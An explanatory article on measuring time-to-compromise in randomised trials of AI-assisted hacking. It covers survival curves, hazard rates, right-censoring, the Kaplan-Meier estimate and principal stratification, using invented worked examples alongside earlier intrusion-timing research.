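# Time-to-compromise and survival analysis in studies of AI-assisted hacking

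## What is time-to-compromise, and how does a timed trial measure it?

Time-to-compromise is the time an attacker takes, from a defined start, to reach a chosen goal on a computer system. Security researchers used the measure long before today's AI models. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) estimated its expected value from the attacker's skill and the known flaws visible on the system. Researchers now also use it as an outcome in experiments on people. They give everyone the same target but only some participants an AI model, then compare how long the two groups take.

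*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) gives two reasons why attack time matters to defenders. Attackers are less likely to pursue an attack that demands more of them, and less likely to succeed at it. The defender also has more chances to notice an intruder who takes longer to get from the first break-in to the final target. If AI shortens that work, both protections weaken, even if no attacker gains a new ability.

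### The experiment

An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a potentially harmful task with and without AI access. The name implies that AI helps, but sometimes it doesn't. Paskov, Wei and colleagues call it a misnomer for that reason in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses "AI evaluation RCT" (randomised controlled trial) instead. The older name is still common in policy work.

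In a randomised trial, chance decides which participants get the AI. Apart from chance differences, the groups then differ only in that access, so a gap between their results is evidence of its effect. The group with the AI is called the AI arm, and the group without it is called the control arm. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the people running them, and 15 of the studies used this design.

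People in the control arm usually have some help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological AI evaluations, describes a typical control group as having basic internet access but no AI. Other trials allow human experts or conventional software. Any result therefore depends on what the control arm had. "AI halved the time" might mean half the time people need with a search engine, and the same model could show a smaller benefit against a control arm with good conventional tools.

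Participants attack a practice target, a computer or small network that researchers have set up for the purpose. Many trials borrow the format of capture-the-flag contests, in which contestants must find a secret piece of text, the flag, hidden on the target. The participant's objective is to read the flag. A program can check the submitted text against the right answer and record the exact time of success, so nobody has to judge whether the attack worked.

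Practice targets are simpler than real ones. The cyber ranges in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) are small, undefended company networks where the attacker already has a foothold. With no defender present, noise that could get an attacker caught doesn't affect the measured time. A researcher working on a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that realism was one of the team's big challenges, since uplift on an unrealistic target is of little interest to anyone.

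Every trial also needs a session limit, the time after which participants must stop even if they haven't reached the objective, because skilled people's time is expensive and some participants would never finish. Limits vary widely. RAND, a US research organisation, gave people eight hours for its capture-the-flag challenges, as Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026). The pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people repairing vulnerable code, allowed 20 minutes. Participants said this was often too short without AI, and the researchers later extended it.

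A success rate means little without the time limit for each session, which published accounts often omit. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that readers often can't tell from AI developers' reports whether participants had a day or a week.

### Reading a time off a log

Medical statisticians have long experience with this kind of measurement because many of their trials record how long patients go before a relapse or death. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) tell researchers to state what the event is and when observation starts and finishes. For time-to-compromise, this means deciding when the clock starts, which event stops it, and what unit of time to use.

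Here is an invented log for one participant in an AI arm. The session limit is 240 minutes from when the target goes live.

| Clock | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | Briefing begins |
| 09:12 | Target goes live and the participant sees the task |
| 09:31 | First question to the AI model |
| 10:20 | Break begins |
| 10:35 | Break ends |
| 11:40 | First submission, which the checker rejects |
| 11:58 | Participant opens the secret file |
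| 12:02 | Checker accepts the second submission |

If the researchers start the clock when the target goes live and stop it at the accepted submission, the time-to-compromise is 170 minutes, or 155 without the break. If they stop at the opening of the file instead, it is 166 minutes, including the break. If they start at the briefing and stop at the accepted submission, it is 182 minutes. All four figures are defensible, so a team could choose the one that best supports its hypothesis after seeing the results. To prevent this, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers name a single primary outcome before the experiment begins. It also recommends logging when each task starts and ends, and separating active time from idle time.

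Comparisons between trials need to account for when the clock starts. If the attacker already has a foothold on the range, the measured time excludes the work of getting in. Two hours on such a range and two hours on a target that participants must first break into therefore represent different amounts of work.

Time measured in days can also be hard to interpret. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift study in a real laboratory, with 153 novices and 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked on several tasks in parallel, so the days it took to finish one task included days spent on others. The researchers therefore treated time to completion as a rough guide to overall efficiency rather than the speed of any one task.

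### Ten people and a curve

In another example, ten participants in one arm again have a limit of 240 minutes. Six reach the objective, at 35, 55, 80, 110, 150 and 200 minutes. The other four are still trying when the session ends.

A survival curve plots the share of participants who have not yet reached the objective against time in minutes. In one example, the curve starts at 100% and stays flat until minute 35, when the first success lowers it to 90%. It drops to 80% at minute 55, then falls in four more steps to 40% at minute 200 and stays there until it ends at minute 240. The name comes from medicine, where the event being timed was often death. In a hacking trial, participants "survive" for as long as they have not succeeded, so the arm whose curve falls faster has the faster attackers.

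In symbols, write T for the time-to-compromise of a participant. T is a random quantity, since people differ and so does their luck. The survival curve is

S(t) = P(T > t),

the probability that T exceeds t. In the example S(0) = 1, S(60) = 0.8 and S(240) = 0.4. The median time is the point at which the curve reaches one half, here 150 minutes. Some authors plot the mirror image, P(T ≤ t) = 1 − S(t), which climbs as people succeed. Da, Xu and Xu (2014), in *A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems*, define time-to-compromise through this rising form, as the probability that a machine has fallen by time t.

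For the four people who ran out of time, the researchers know only that T is greater than 240 minutes. They might have succeeded at 250 minutes, or never. Their times are right-censored, which means that each is known only to be longer than the time observed. Censoring is usually caused by a session limit, but it also happens when a participant goes home early or their practice target crashes. Recording 240 minutes as the finishing time for these four would make them look faster than they are.

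The survival curve describes everyone who began, while the hazard is the rate at which participants who have not yet succeeded do so at a given moment. Grouping the ten people by hour gives a rough version of the hazard.

| Hour | Still trying at its start | Succeed during it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Second | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Third | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Fourth | 5 | 1 | 20% |

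Successes fall from two an hour to one, and a reader of the raw counts might think that the task got harder or that people tired. The shares show no such decline. About one in five of those still trying succeeds in each hour, and the curve flattens because fewer people are left to succeed. (With ten people, the wobble between 17% and 25% means nothing.)

To define the hazard exactly, shrink the hour to a very short interval Δt:

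h(t) = lim P(t < T ≤ t + Δt | T > t) / Δt, as Δt goes to 0.

The vertical bar means "given that", so the formula counts only people who have not succeeded by t. Dividing by Δt makes the hazard a rate, such as 0.23 per hour, rather than a probability. Clark and colleagues point out that if you know either the hazard or the survival curve, you can work out the other. When the hazard is a constant λ, the survival curve is S(t) = e^(−λt). A constant hazard of 0.23 per hour gives S = e^(−0.92) after four hours, or about 0.40, which is where the ten-person curve ends.

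In practice, the hazard may not be constant. It would rise during a task that takes long preparation before anything works. In a group of mixed ability, it could fall over time because the more able people finish early, so those still working are less able on average.

### Time or a count of successes

The simplest way to report the ten-person trial is by its success rate, six out of ten. This rate equals 1 − S(240), so it reflects only one point on the survival curve, the session limit of 240 minutes. Suppose a second arm also had six successes, at 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 55 minutes. Both arms have the same number of successes, but all six in the second arm came within an hour, compared with only two in the first. With a one-hour session limit, the same people doing the same work would have produced a large difference in success rates.

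Clark and colleagues describe a lung cancer trial in which the cancer returned in 81% of patients on one treatment and 69% on the other. They call these figures potentially misleading because they don't show how long patients stayed well before relapsing. The median time without relapse was 232 days in one group and 402 in the other.

The biology trial had a similar result. In its cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded against 55.3% of the control arm, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also found that the AI arm succeeded about six days earlier on average (P = 0.02). This is only suggestive, because they found no significant time difference on the other tasks, and the average includes people who never finished, so part of the six-day difference reflects more successes rather than faster ones.

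Time and success rate can also favor different groups. In the code-repair pilot, which had only eight participants, people with AI averaged 13.8 minutes against 15.6 without it, but slightly fewer of their repairs worked (50% against 56%). Neither difference is reliable with so few participants, but a team that had planned to report whichever outcome looked better could have chosen between the two.

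Measuring time is most useful when nearly everyone succeeds. If 19 out of 20 people in each arm reach the objective, the success count cannot show an effect of AI, however large, which statisticians call a ceiling effect. Hacking trials are quickly approaching that ceiling. Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's challenges to an agent, an AI system that runs tools and carries out many steps by itself. Almost everyone using the chatbots of 2025 had failed the harder challenges, but the agent, using models available in April 2026, solved every one in under an hour. Time can still distinguish one capable system from another on targets like these, where a success count no longer can.

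Time is the wrong outcome to measure when the question is whether a person can do the task at all. Only 4 of 77 people in the AI arm of the biology trial completed the core sequence of tasks, and 5 of 76 in the control arm. Those nine finishing times give researchers almost no information about how AI affected the other 144 people. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on the harder challenges in a RAND trial. Researchers learn more by recording how far each participant got when success is this rare. Hong and colleagues did this in the biology trial and found the AI arm ahead at 21 of 22 steps.

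*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that speed can also be a poor measure of skill. Someone who passes every problem to a model may finish sooner without understanding any more than before. That may not matter for estimating the threat, since a real attacker would keep using the model, but it matters a great deal for a claim that AI made people better hackers.

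A session limit also hides the difference between participants who are slow and those who can't succeed at all. An eight-hour trial records T > 8 hours both for someone who needed nine hours and for someone who would have failed after nine months. The difference matters because a determined attacker with no deadline can keep working past the eighth hour.

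## What did security research know about attack times before AI trials?

In February 1993, a team at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg ran what was probably the first controlled experiment to time attackers. They invited students to break into a working computer system and set no end date. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) reasoned that people who know the deadline may adjust their effort to it. After some weeks the students had largely stopped working, so the team announced a closing date to get them working again.

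The idea behind the experiment came from reliability engineering, where engineers estimate the probability that a machine runs for a given time without failing. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, wanted a similar measure of a system's ability to resist attack, because the security ratings of the day at best reflected how extensive its safeguards were. Olovsson and colleagues replaced calendar time with effort, because hours in which nobody attacks a system are no evidence of its resistance. Effort was supposed to combine the attacker's working time with skill, education, experience, money and other resources. Plotted against effort, the probability that a system has survived forms a survival curve.

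### Students against a working network

The target in 1993 was 22 workstations and a file server that other people used every day. All the attackers had ordinary accounts and physical access to the workstations, so their times don't include the work of gaining initial access. The researchers chose final-year computer engineering students with a strong interest in computers, and wanted them as alike as possible because nobody knew how to quantify expertise. Twenty-two people came to the briefing and thirteen took part. Over seven weeks they submitted 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first days.

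The students had to fill in one part of a form before each attack, another during it and a third just afterwards. They also had to fill in a separate form for each breach, recording when it happened. As a check on these forms, the system logged more than 73,000 commands and programs that the attackers ran.

The resulting time data were still poor. Some students counted planning time, while others counted only time at the keyboard. Several worked on more than one attack at once and couldn't say how long they had spent on each. Forms arrived late, or without dates and units. The students also disagreed about what a breach was, so one might file a single report for the same work that another split into two. Some stopped once they had full control of the server, disappointed that it had been so easy.

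Olovsson and colleagues found no way to turn these records into a single measure of effort. One attacker's program, for example, ran for about 24 hours on 22 workstations in parallel. That run could count as the short time a person needed to set it up, as one day, or as 22 days of machine time.

The Chalmers group repeated the exercise with other students and systems. In *On the modelling of preventive security based on a PC network intrusion* (Gustafson, Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996), undergraduates attacked a network of personal computers and reported continuously on their work. The best-known results come from *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997), which used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. Attackers rarely succeed in the first, the learning phase, and *An Empirical Model of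 the Security Intrusion Process* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996) attributes any breach in this phase to luck. Success is much more likely in the standard attack phase and becomes unlikely again in the innovative phase, when attackers have to devise new methods.

Within the standard phase, the times between breaches looked exponentially distributed, which would mean that the hazard was constant. An attacker who had worked for ten hours since the last breach would be no closer to the next one than an attacker who had just begun. If that is right, engineers can analyze break-ins with the mathematics they already use for component failures. McQueen and colleagues, whose model is described next, report that a team of two attackers in these experiments needed about 4 hours per compromise on average. If the hazard was constant, that average implies a rate of 0.25 per hour, so half of the waits would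 be shorter than 2.8 hours and about one in seven would be longer than eight.

The evidence for a constant hazard was thinner than later citations suggest. Jonsson's doctoral thesis, *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996), concludes from statistical tests only that an exponential distribution is "not improbable". With a small set of times, such a test often can't distinguish an exponential distribution from several others. The result also covers only one phase of an attack. Jonsson and Olovsson hypothesized that over a whole attack the chance of success starts low, rises and then falls again, which a constant hazard can't describe. And they timed the gaps between breaches, whereas an uplift trial usually measures how long a participant takes to first succeed on an unfamiliar target, including time spent learning.

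### A model with three processes

McQueen and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory needed to quantify how much safer a set of security fixes had made a small industrial control system. They had no timings of attacks on that system, so they built a model from the data they could find and filled the gaps with assumptions. The model estimates how long an attacker needs to gain a given level of control over one component, such as a server.

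The model distinguishes attackers by whether they have a working exploit, meaning code or a procedure that takes advantage of a flaw. In Process 1 the attacker already has one that fits a known flaw on the component. The probability of this is

P₁ = 1 − e^(−vm/k),

where v is the number of known flaws on the component, m is the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and k is the number of known flaws in the world, which was 9,447 in the database they used. More flaws or more exploits make a match likelier. The value of m depends on skill: 50 for a novice, 150 for a beginner, 250 for an intermediate attacker and 450 for an expert. Process 1 takes one working day on average, whatever the attacker's skill.

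Process 2 applies when the component has known flaws but the attacker has no exploit ready for any of them. The attacker picks a flaw at random, tries to find or write an exploit for it, and moves on to another if that fails. Each try takes 5.8 days on average. Skill is represented by f, the share of flaws that an attacker of a given level can exploit: 15%, 30%, 55% and 100% for the four levels, from novice to expert. An attacker who can exploit a of the v flaws needs (v + 1)/(a + 1) tries on average, which is a simpler form of the sum in the paper. An expert therefore always needs one try, while a novice facing 19 flaws needs about five, or 30 days.

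In Process 3 none of the known flaws is any use, and the attacker has to wait for a new one or discover it. New flaws appear every 30.42 days on average, but a novice can use only 15% of them and so needs between six and seven to come along. The expected time is

t₃ = (1/f − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8 days.

McQueen and colleagues subtract half an interval because they assume the attacker arrives, on average, midway between two flaws. This conflicts with their assumption that new flaws arrive at a constant rate. With a constant hazard, the expected wait for the next flaw is the full 30.42-day interval, no matter when the attacker starts watching.

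The last step weights the three times by how likely each process is:

T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃(1 − P₁)u,

where u = (1 − f)^v is the approximate chance that the attacker can use none of the known flaws.

The weakest component of the control system had 19 known flaws. For an expert attacking it, vm/k is 19 × 450/9,447, or 0.905, so P₁ is about 0.595. An expert can use every flaw, so u is zero and Process 3 drops out. The expected time is 0.595 × 1 + 0.405 × 5.8, or 2.9 days. After the fixes, 11 flaws remained on that component, and the same calculation gives 3.8 days. With no known flaws, it would be 21.0 days. The fixes removed 86% of the serious flaws across the whole system, but they added less than a day to an expert's expected time because an attacker targets the weakest component.

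For a novice facing the 19 flaws, McQueen and colleagues report a time-to-compromise of 55.5 days, but their printed equations give only about 34. With either figure, an expert in the model is more than ten times as fast as a novice. That ratio follows from the values of m and f and did not require observing novices or experts at work. The table below gives the origins of m, f and the other inputs.

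| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Time with an exploit ready | 8 hours | Chosen "somewhat arbitrarily", between the Chalmers average and another writer's "few days" |
| Exploits a novice has ready | 50 | Count of easy exploits on one website |
| Exploits at higher skill levels | 150, 250, 450 | Assumed |
| Share of flaws usable at each level | 15% to 100% | One expert's judgement of 20 flaws |
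| Time per try without an exploit | 5.8 days | Industry average from the announcement of a flaw to public exploit code |
| Time between new flaws | 30.42 days | Estimate from published data on operating systems |

Only the 8 hours is linked, and only loosely, to attacks that researchers timed. McQueen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the 4 hours from Chalmers was a two-person team's total or the time each member spent, which would make 8. The 5.8 days is a real measurement, in calendar days, of how soon anyone in the world published code, but the formula adds it to an eight-hour working day as if the two were the same unit.

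McQueen and colleagues acknowledged these limitations, describing their results as unvalidated approximations, and planned experiments to test them. In their model, every attacker eventually gets in, and better inputs would not change this. This property matters particularly for uplift studies. Even against a component with no known flaws, where a novice needs 193 days on average, every novice eventually succeeds.

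### Later versions of the model

McQueen and colleagues timed single components, but an intruder usually has to pass through several. Leversage and Byres (2008), in *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise*, extended the estimate to a whole system. They divide a network map into zones and describe the attacker's possible states in each. They predict the attacker's route with a model biologists use for predator behavior. An algorithm then estimates the time in each state and combines these times into an interval for an attacker of a given skill level. Their overall approach comes from physical security, where a barrier needs to hold for longer than guards take to notice an intruder and respond.

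An interval shows uncertainty that a single number leaves out, and managers can use it to compare two designs for the same network. But the routes are modelled as Markov chains, in which the attacker's next move depends only on the current state. McQueen and colleagues had already doubted that this suits an intelligent adversary, who remembers what failed. In a thesis, Jonsson also warned that the exponentially distributed times in ordinary Markov models may not hold for security, and suggested dividing the process into phases instead.

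Other researchers worked on how the model treats flaws. The 2005 model counts a flaw that takes an afternoon to exploit the same as one that takes a month. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (2018) corrects the original's mathematical shortcomings and adds information from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard way to rate how hard a flaw is to exploit and how much harm it can do. It also replaces the four skill levels with a continuous scale. *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities* (Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt, 2022) updates the definition of time-to-compromise for industrial control systems, the kind of system McQueen's team had studied.

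These versions can rank flaws and networks more sensibly than the original could. But they are hardly better evidence of how many hours an attack takes, because a difficulty score is itself a judgement on a graded scale. A flaw with a "low" complexity rating should be quicker to exploit than one with a "high" rating, but judging from the ratings alone, the difference could be an hour or a week. Attack simulators, which string many such steps together, also need a time distribution for every step, and there is little research on how to choose those distributions.

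### A test of the constant hazard on real intrusions

Hannes Holm tested the exponential assumption on field data in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014). The data covered all intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. If the hazard were constant, the times between intrusions would follow an exponential distribution, and the number of intrusions in a period the matching Poisson distribution.

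Other distributions fitted significantly better. The log-normal, whose hazard rises to a peak and then declines, was a better fit for the time between intrusions, and the Pareto, whose hazard falls from the start, was a better fit for the time until a computer's first intrusion. Holm also found that the more intrusions a computer had already suffered, the sooner the next one tended to come.

The hazard may have fallen because the easiest computers were compromised first, even if no computer became safer. This mix of easy and hard computers could also explain why intrusions came faster on computers that had already had several, since those are likely to be the easy ones.

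The choice of curve greatly affects predictions. Suppose, in an invented example, that half of a group of computers are compromised within ten days. With a constant hazard, which gives an exponential curve, only 3% would still be intact after fifty days. A Pareto curve that starts at day one and also reaches one half at day ten would leave 31% intact. If the Pareto curve were correct, someone who fitted an exponential to the first ten days would badly underestimate how many machines stay intact. The average time to compromise would also be a poor summary, because a few very long times dominate it, and for this Pareto curve it is infinite.

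Holm's result is evidence against assuming a constant hazard by default for computers in the field, but it is weaker evidence about a person working on one target. Calendar time on those 260,000 computers included periods when nobody was attacking, a problem that Olovsson and colleagues had raised in 1993. The data also contain only detected intrusions. The log-normal curve might reflect how often attackers arrive rather than how long they need once they start. The shape of the hazard in a hacking trial is therefore a modelling choice to check against the trial's own data, because neither the Chalmers work nor Holm's establishes what that shape will be.

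### Skilled attackers on a modern range

Better records of human attackers now come from the GAMBiT project (Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats), which ran three experiments between July 2024 and March 2025, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers. The attackers spent two eight-hour days on a simulated company network, pursuing realistic goals such as finding valuable machines and getting data out. They all started from identical virtual computers and set their own pace.

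The Chalmers students had to log their own hours, whereas GAMBiT recorded its participants' keystrokes, terminal commands and network traffic, along with intrusion detection alerts and the attackers' own notes. With such records, researchers can separate active work from idle time and see when a person moved from one step to the next. They could also check whether fast attackers trigger more alerts than slow ones. Participants also filled in questionnaires on their background and personality, because the project studies the biases that affect attackers' decisions.

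Self-paced work toward several goals has no single endpoint, however. To get a time-to-compromise from these logs, a researcher has to pick an objective, preferably before looking at the data, and find when each person reached it.

### Why these times can't serve as a control arm

The Chalmers students already had help in 1993. About two-thirds of the methods they tried were standard ones, which relied on flaws they knew of in advance, on existing software, or on both. Olovsson and colleagues realised that a student's working hours didn't measure how much public software contributed to the result. Comparing students who used it with students who didn't wouldn't have measured this either, because the students chose their own methods, and those who knew about a good tool may well have known more in general.

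The model of McQueen and colleagues can represent AI help only as a change in its inputs. If AI gave a novice everything the paper's table assigns to an expert, the published equations would cut the expected time from about 34 days to 2.9 days. The model doesn't predict how much AI would change the inputs, if at all. It also allows no effect on the time needed once an exploit is ready, which it sets at one working day for everyone.

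A published time is a poor baseline for a trial that tests only people with AI, because the trial would differ from the earlier study in its people, target and rules as well as in the AI. The 4-hour figure from Chalmers, for example, describes pairs of attackers on a university's computers in the 1990s. GAMBiT's attackers are a closer match for the professionals in a present-day trial, but the same problem remains unless the new participants face the same network under the same conditions. Even then, the two groups might differ in skill unless people were randomly assigned to use AI, and randomly splitting the 20 people in one experiment would have revealed only a large effect.

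## What should be done with participants who run out of time?

Participants who run out of time have right-censored times. Leaving these participants out of the analysis, or giving them a made-up time, can make an AI model that helps attackers appear to slow them down.

The standard remedy is a survival curve that counts each person only for as long as researchers observed them. Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, described it for patients who lose contact with their doctors and for vacuum tubes that break during a test. They note that another writer proposed the same estimate in 1912, but that later researchers seem to have overlooked it.

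### The Kaplan-Meier estimate by hand

Suppose ten people each have eight hours to attack a target. Four reach the objective, at 2, 3, 5 and 7 hours. One leaves at 4 hours without succeeding, and the other five are still working when time runs out.

Nobody knows whether the person who went home would have succeeded between hours 4 and 8. Kaplan and Meier avoid this problem by looking only at the people still working at the time of each success. They calculate the share of those people who have still not succeeded just afterwards, then multiply the shares together.

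| Hour | Still working just before | What happens | Share not succeeding | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | One succeeds | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 9 | One succeeds | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 8 | One leaves | – | 0.80 |
| 5 | 7 | One succeeds | 6/7 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 6 | One succeeds | 5/6 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 5 | Session ends | – | 0.57 |

In symbols, if dᵢ people succeed at time tᵢ and nᵢ were still working just before, the estimate is

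S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all success times tᵢ up to t.

The curve ends at 0.57, so the estimated chance of success within eight hours is 43%. The raw success rate is four out of ten, or 40%. The extra three points come from the person who left. Two of the seven people who kept working after that succeeded, so the estimate in effect assumes the person who left had a two-in-seven chance of succeeding.

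With ten people, the difference between 40% and 43% is tiny compared with the sampling error. Kaplan and Meier's formula for the variance of the curve gives a standard error of about 16 percentage points here, so a rough 95% interval for the success rate runs from 11% to 75%.

The curve also has to stop at hour 8. Kaplan and Meier point out that when the longest observation ends without the event, the later curve is known only to lie between its last value and zero. Even the last drop, from 0.69 to 0.57, is based on six people. For this reason, *Reporting of loss to follow-up information in randomised controlled trials* repeats advice to print the number of people still under observation beside the curve and, in small studies, to mark on the curve when each censored person left.

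The method works for software as well as people. *Too much information*, a study of programs that solve logic problems, uses it because waiting for every run to finish would have taken too much computing time. A trial of AI agents could treat runs that hit the time limit the same way.

### What the shortcuts get wrong

Dropping everyone who didn't finish is the quickest approach, but it makes the success rate look too high. The four finishers took 4.25 hours on average, and a curve drawn from them alone would reach zero at hour 7, as if all ten participants had succeeded by then, when six had not.

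Kaplan and Meier show how large this error can be. In their example, researchers test 100 items for two years, and 70 fail in the first year and 15 in the second. They test another 1,000 items for only one year, and 250 are still working at the end of it. Combining both groups properly gives an estimate that 12.7% of items last two years. Leaving out the 250 lowers the estimate to 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call "an absurd result".

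Another shortcut is to enter the time at which observation ended as if the person had succeeded then. In the ten-person trial this means 4 hours for the person who left and 8 hours for each of the five at the end, which makes the average 6.1 hours. All six of those entries are too low. The error also shrinks differences between arms. Take three people who would need 4, 12 and 20 hours without AI and exactly half as long with it. With an eight-hour limit, the recorded times are 4, 8 and 8 hours without AI and 2, 6 and 8 with it. The ratio of the averages is 1.25, although AI made everyone twice as fast. (An average that counts no time beyond eight hours can be a useful measure in its own right, called restricted mean time, but it is not the average time people need.)

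Researchers can also count everyone who didn't finish as a failure, which gives a success rate of 40%. This is correct for the five people who worked until the end, as long as the claim is only about success within eight hours. For the person who left at hour 4, it assumes that four more hours would have made no difference. Medical researchers once made the same kind of assumption. *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve* explains that their survival estimate came out too high if they assumed patients with short follow-up had lived until the end of the study. In a hacking trial, counting people who leave early as failures makes the success rate too low, and the error grows with the number who leave.

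### The finishers-only trap

Dropping participants who run out of time distorts the results more when a study compares two arms. Suppose the same ten people could attack the same target twice, once without AI and once with it, and learn nothing from the first attempt.

| Person | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1.5 |
| C | 5 | 2.5 |
| D | 7 | 3.5 |
| E | Not within 8 | 6 |
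| F | Not within 8 | 7 |
| G | Not within 8 | 7.5 |
| H | Not within 8 | 7.9 |
| I and J | Not within 8 | Not within 8 |
| **Average among finishers** | **4.25** | **4.6** |

AI halved the time of the first four people and enabled four more to finish. It hurt nobody, yet the average time among finishers rose from 4.25 to 4.6 hours. This is because the four added finishers, E, F, G and H, are slow even with AI and weren't included in the average without it.

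The survival curves give the right impression. The curve with AI is lower from the first hour onwards, and by hour 8 it has fallen to 20%, compared with 60% without AI.

A finishers-only comparison can also exaggerate how much AI speeds people up. Suppose instead that AI does nothing for A, B, C and D but lets each of the next four finish in one hour. The average among finishers falls to 2.6 hours. A reader would conclude that AI makes capable attackers 1.6 times as fast, even though the people who could already finish got no faster. The speed figures that Aguirre and colleagues give for the RAND trial cover only people who completed a challenge, so they could be too high or too low.

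Randomising participants doesn't prevent this, because they finish after allocation and AI affects who finishes. The finishers in a large control arm would be people like A to D, and those in the AI arm would be people like A to H. For the same reason, *A unified framework for bounding causal effects* (2024) calls a direct comparison of survivors in two medical groups "unfair".

*Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) gives an invented medical example in which the error is even larger. A drug trial scores quality of life after two years, which is possible only for patients still alive. One patient in five would survive with or without the drug, and the drug raises their average score from 700 to 900. Two in five would survive only with the drug, and would score 600. One in five would survive only without it, and would score 800. The rest would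 die either way. The surviving patients average 700 with the drug and 750 without it. Comparing only the survivors would suggest that the drug lowers quality of life by 50 points, but it adds 200 points for the patients who would survive either way, the only ones who could be scored in both arms.

### Comparing people who would have finished anyway

Rubin's analysis uses principal stratification, a framework that he and Constantine Frangakis published in 2002. It groups people by what would happen to them in both arms, not just the arm they were in. A hacking trial has four of these groups, called principal strata: people who would finish with or without AI (always-finishers), only with it, only without it, or in neither case. Random allocation can't change a person's stratum, because the stratum depends on both possible outcomes. Comparing times within the always-finishers therefore gives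 a true effect of AI. In the table, the always-finishers are A, B, C and D, and AI saves them 2.1 hours on average.

In a real trial, each person is in only one arm, so the data don't show who belongs to which stratum. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains, for survival, that randomisation reveals the rate in each arm but not how the same person's outcomes in the two arms are related. If 40% finish without AI and 80% finish with it, always-finishers could make up anywhere from 20% to 40% of participants.

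Researchers can narrow this down with assumptions, for example that AI never stops anyone who would have finished without it. Everyone who finishes in the control arm must then be an always-finisher. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* applies the same logic to patients who survive without treatment. In the ten-person example, always-finishers are then 40% of participants and half of the finishers in the AI arm, but the data don't show which half. Their average time with AI could be anywhere from 2.1 hours, if they are the fastest four, to 7.1 hours, if they are the slowest four. The control arm's average is 4.25 hours, so the effect of AI lies between 2.1 hours saved and 2.9 hours lost.

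If we also assume that, with AI, always-finishers are at least as fast as people who need AI to finish, then their average time with AI is at most 4.6 hours, the average for all finishers in that arm. This reduces the possible loss to 0.4 hours. Under these two assumptions, the finishers-only comparison gives the least favourable estimate of AI's effect on speed that is consistent with the data.

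Narrow bounds can be wrong if the assumptions behind them are false. In Rubin's drug example, the bounds without either assumption run from −200 to 200 and just include the true effect of 200. Assuming that the drug never kills anyone narrows them to between −150 and 0, which excludes the true effect because the drug does kill some patients. The matching assumption, that AI never prevents a success, is also open to doubt, since bad advice can lead someone to try an approach that fails. In the biology trial, Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Of 22 steps, the AI arm was behind only on final completion of that task. The shortfall could be due to chance, but it makes the assumption unsafe to rely on.

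Collecting better information about the participants is safer than making stronger assumptions. Rubin shows that a measurement taken before the trial can recover the true effect if it predicts who will survive and how well. For hackers, the measurement could be a skills test before random allocation. If the test reliably showed who could finish unaided, researchers could compare those people across the arms. Progress during the session can't replace the test, because AI may already have affected it.

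Statisticians disagree about whether a trial should aim for this kind of result. In a panel discussion at the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that researchers have no idea who the people in such a stratum are, in the trial or in the next population. Devan Mehrotra replied that a landmark HIV vaccine trial had used principal stratification for a preplanned primary analysis. That trial asked how vaccination affects the amount of virus in people who would become infected with or without the vaccine, because uninfected people have no virus to measure.

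Hacking trials have less need of this approach. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) separates outcomes that exist but go unrecorded from outcomes that are undefined. Someone who would need nine hours has a time-to-compromise even if the researchers stopped watching at eight, so they belong in the survival curve. The group of always-finishers also changes with the session limit. Only A and B would qualify under a three-hour limit. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) describes the same kind of shift in medical studies as follow-up gets longer.

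The whole-arm curve gives a well-defined effect, but that effect mixes two others. A lower curve in the AI arm may mean that capable people got faster, that more people finished, or both. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (Zehavi and Nevo, 2021) describes the same problem for outcomes that combine survival with a score. The mixing doesn't matter for estimating how many attackers would get in by a given hour, but a claim that AI doubles the speed of people who could already do the job requires principal strata.

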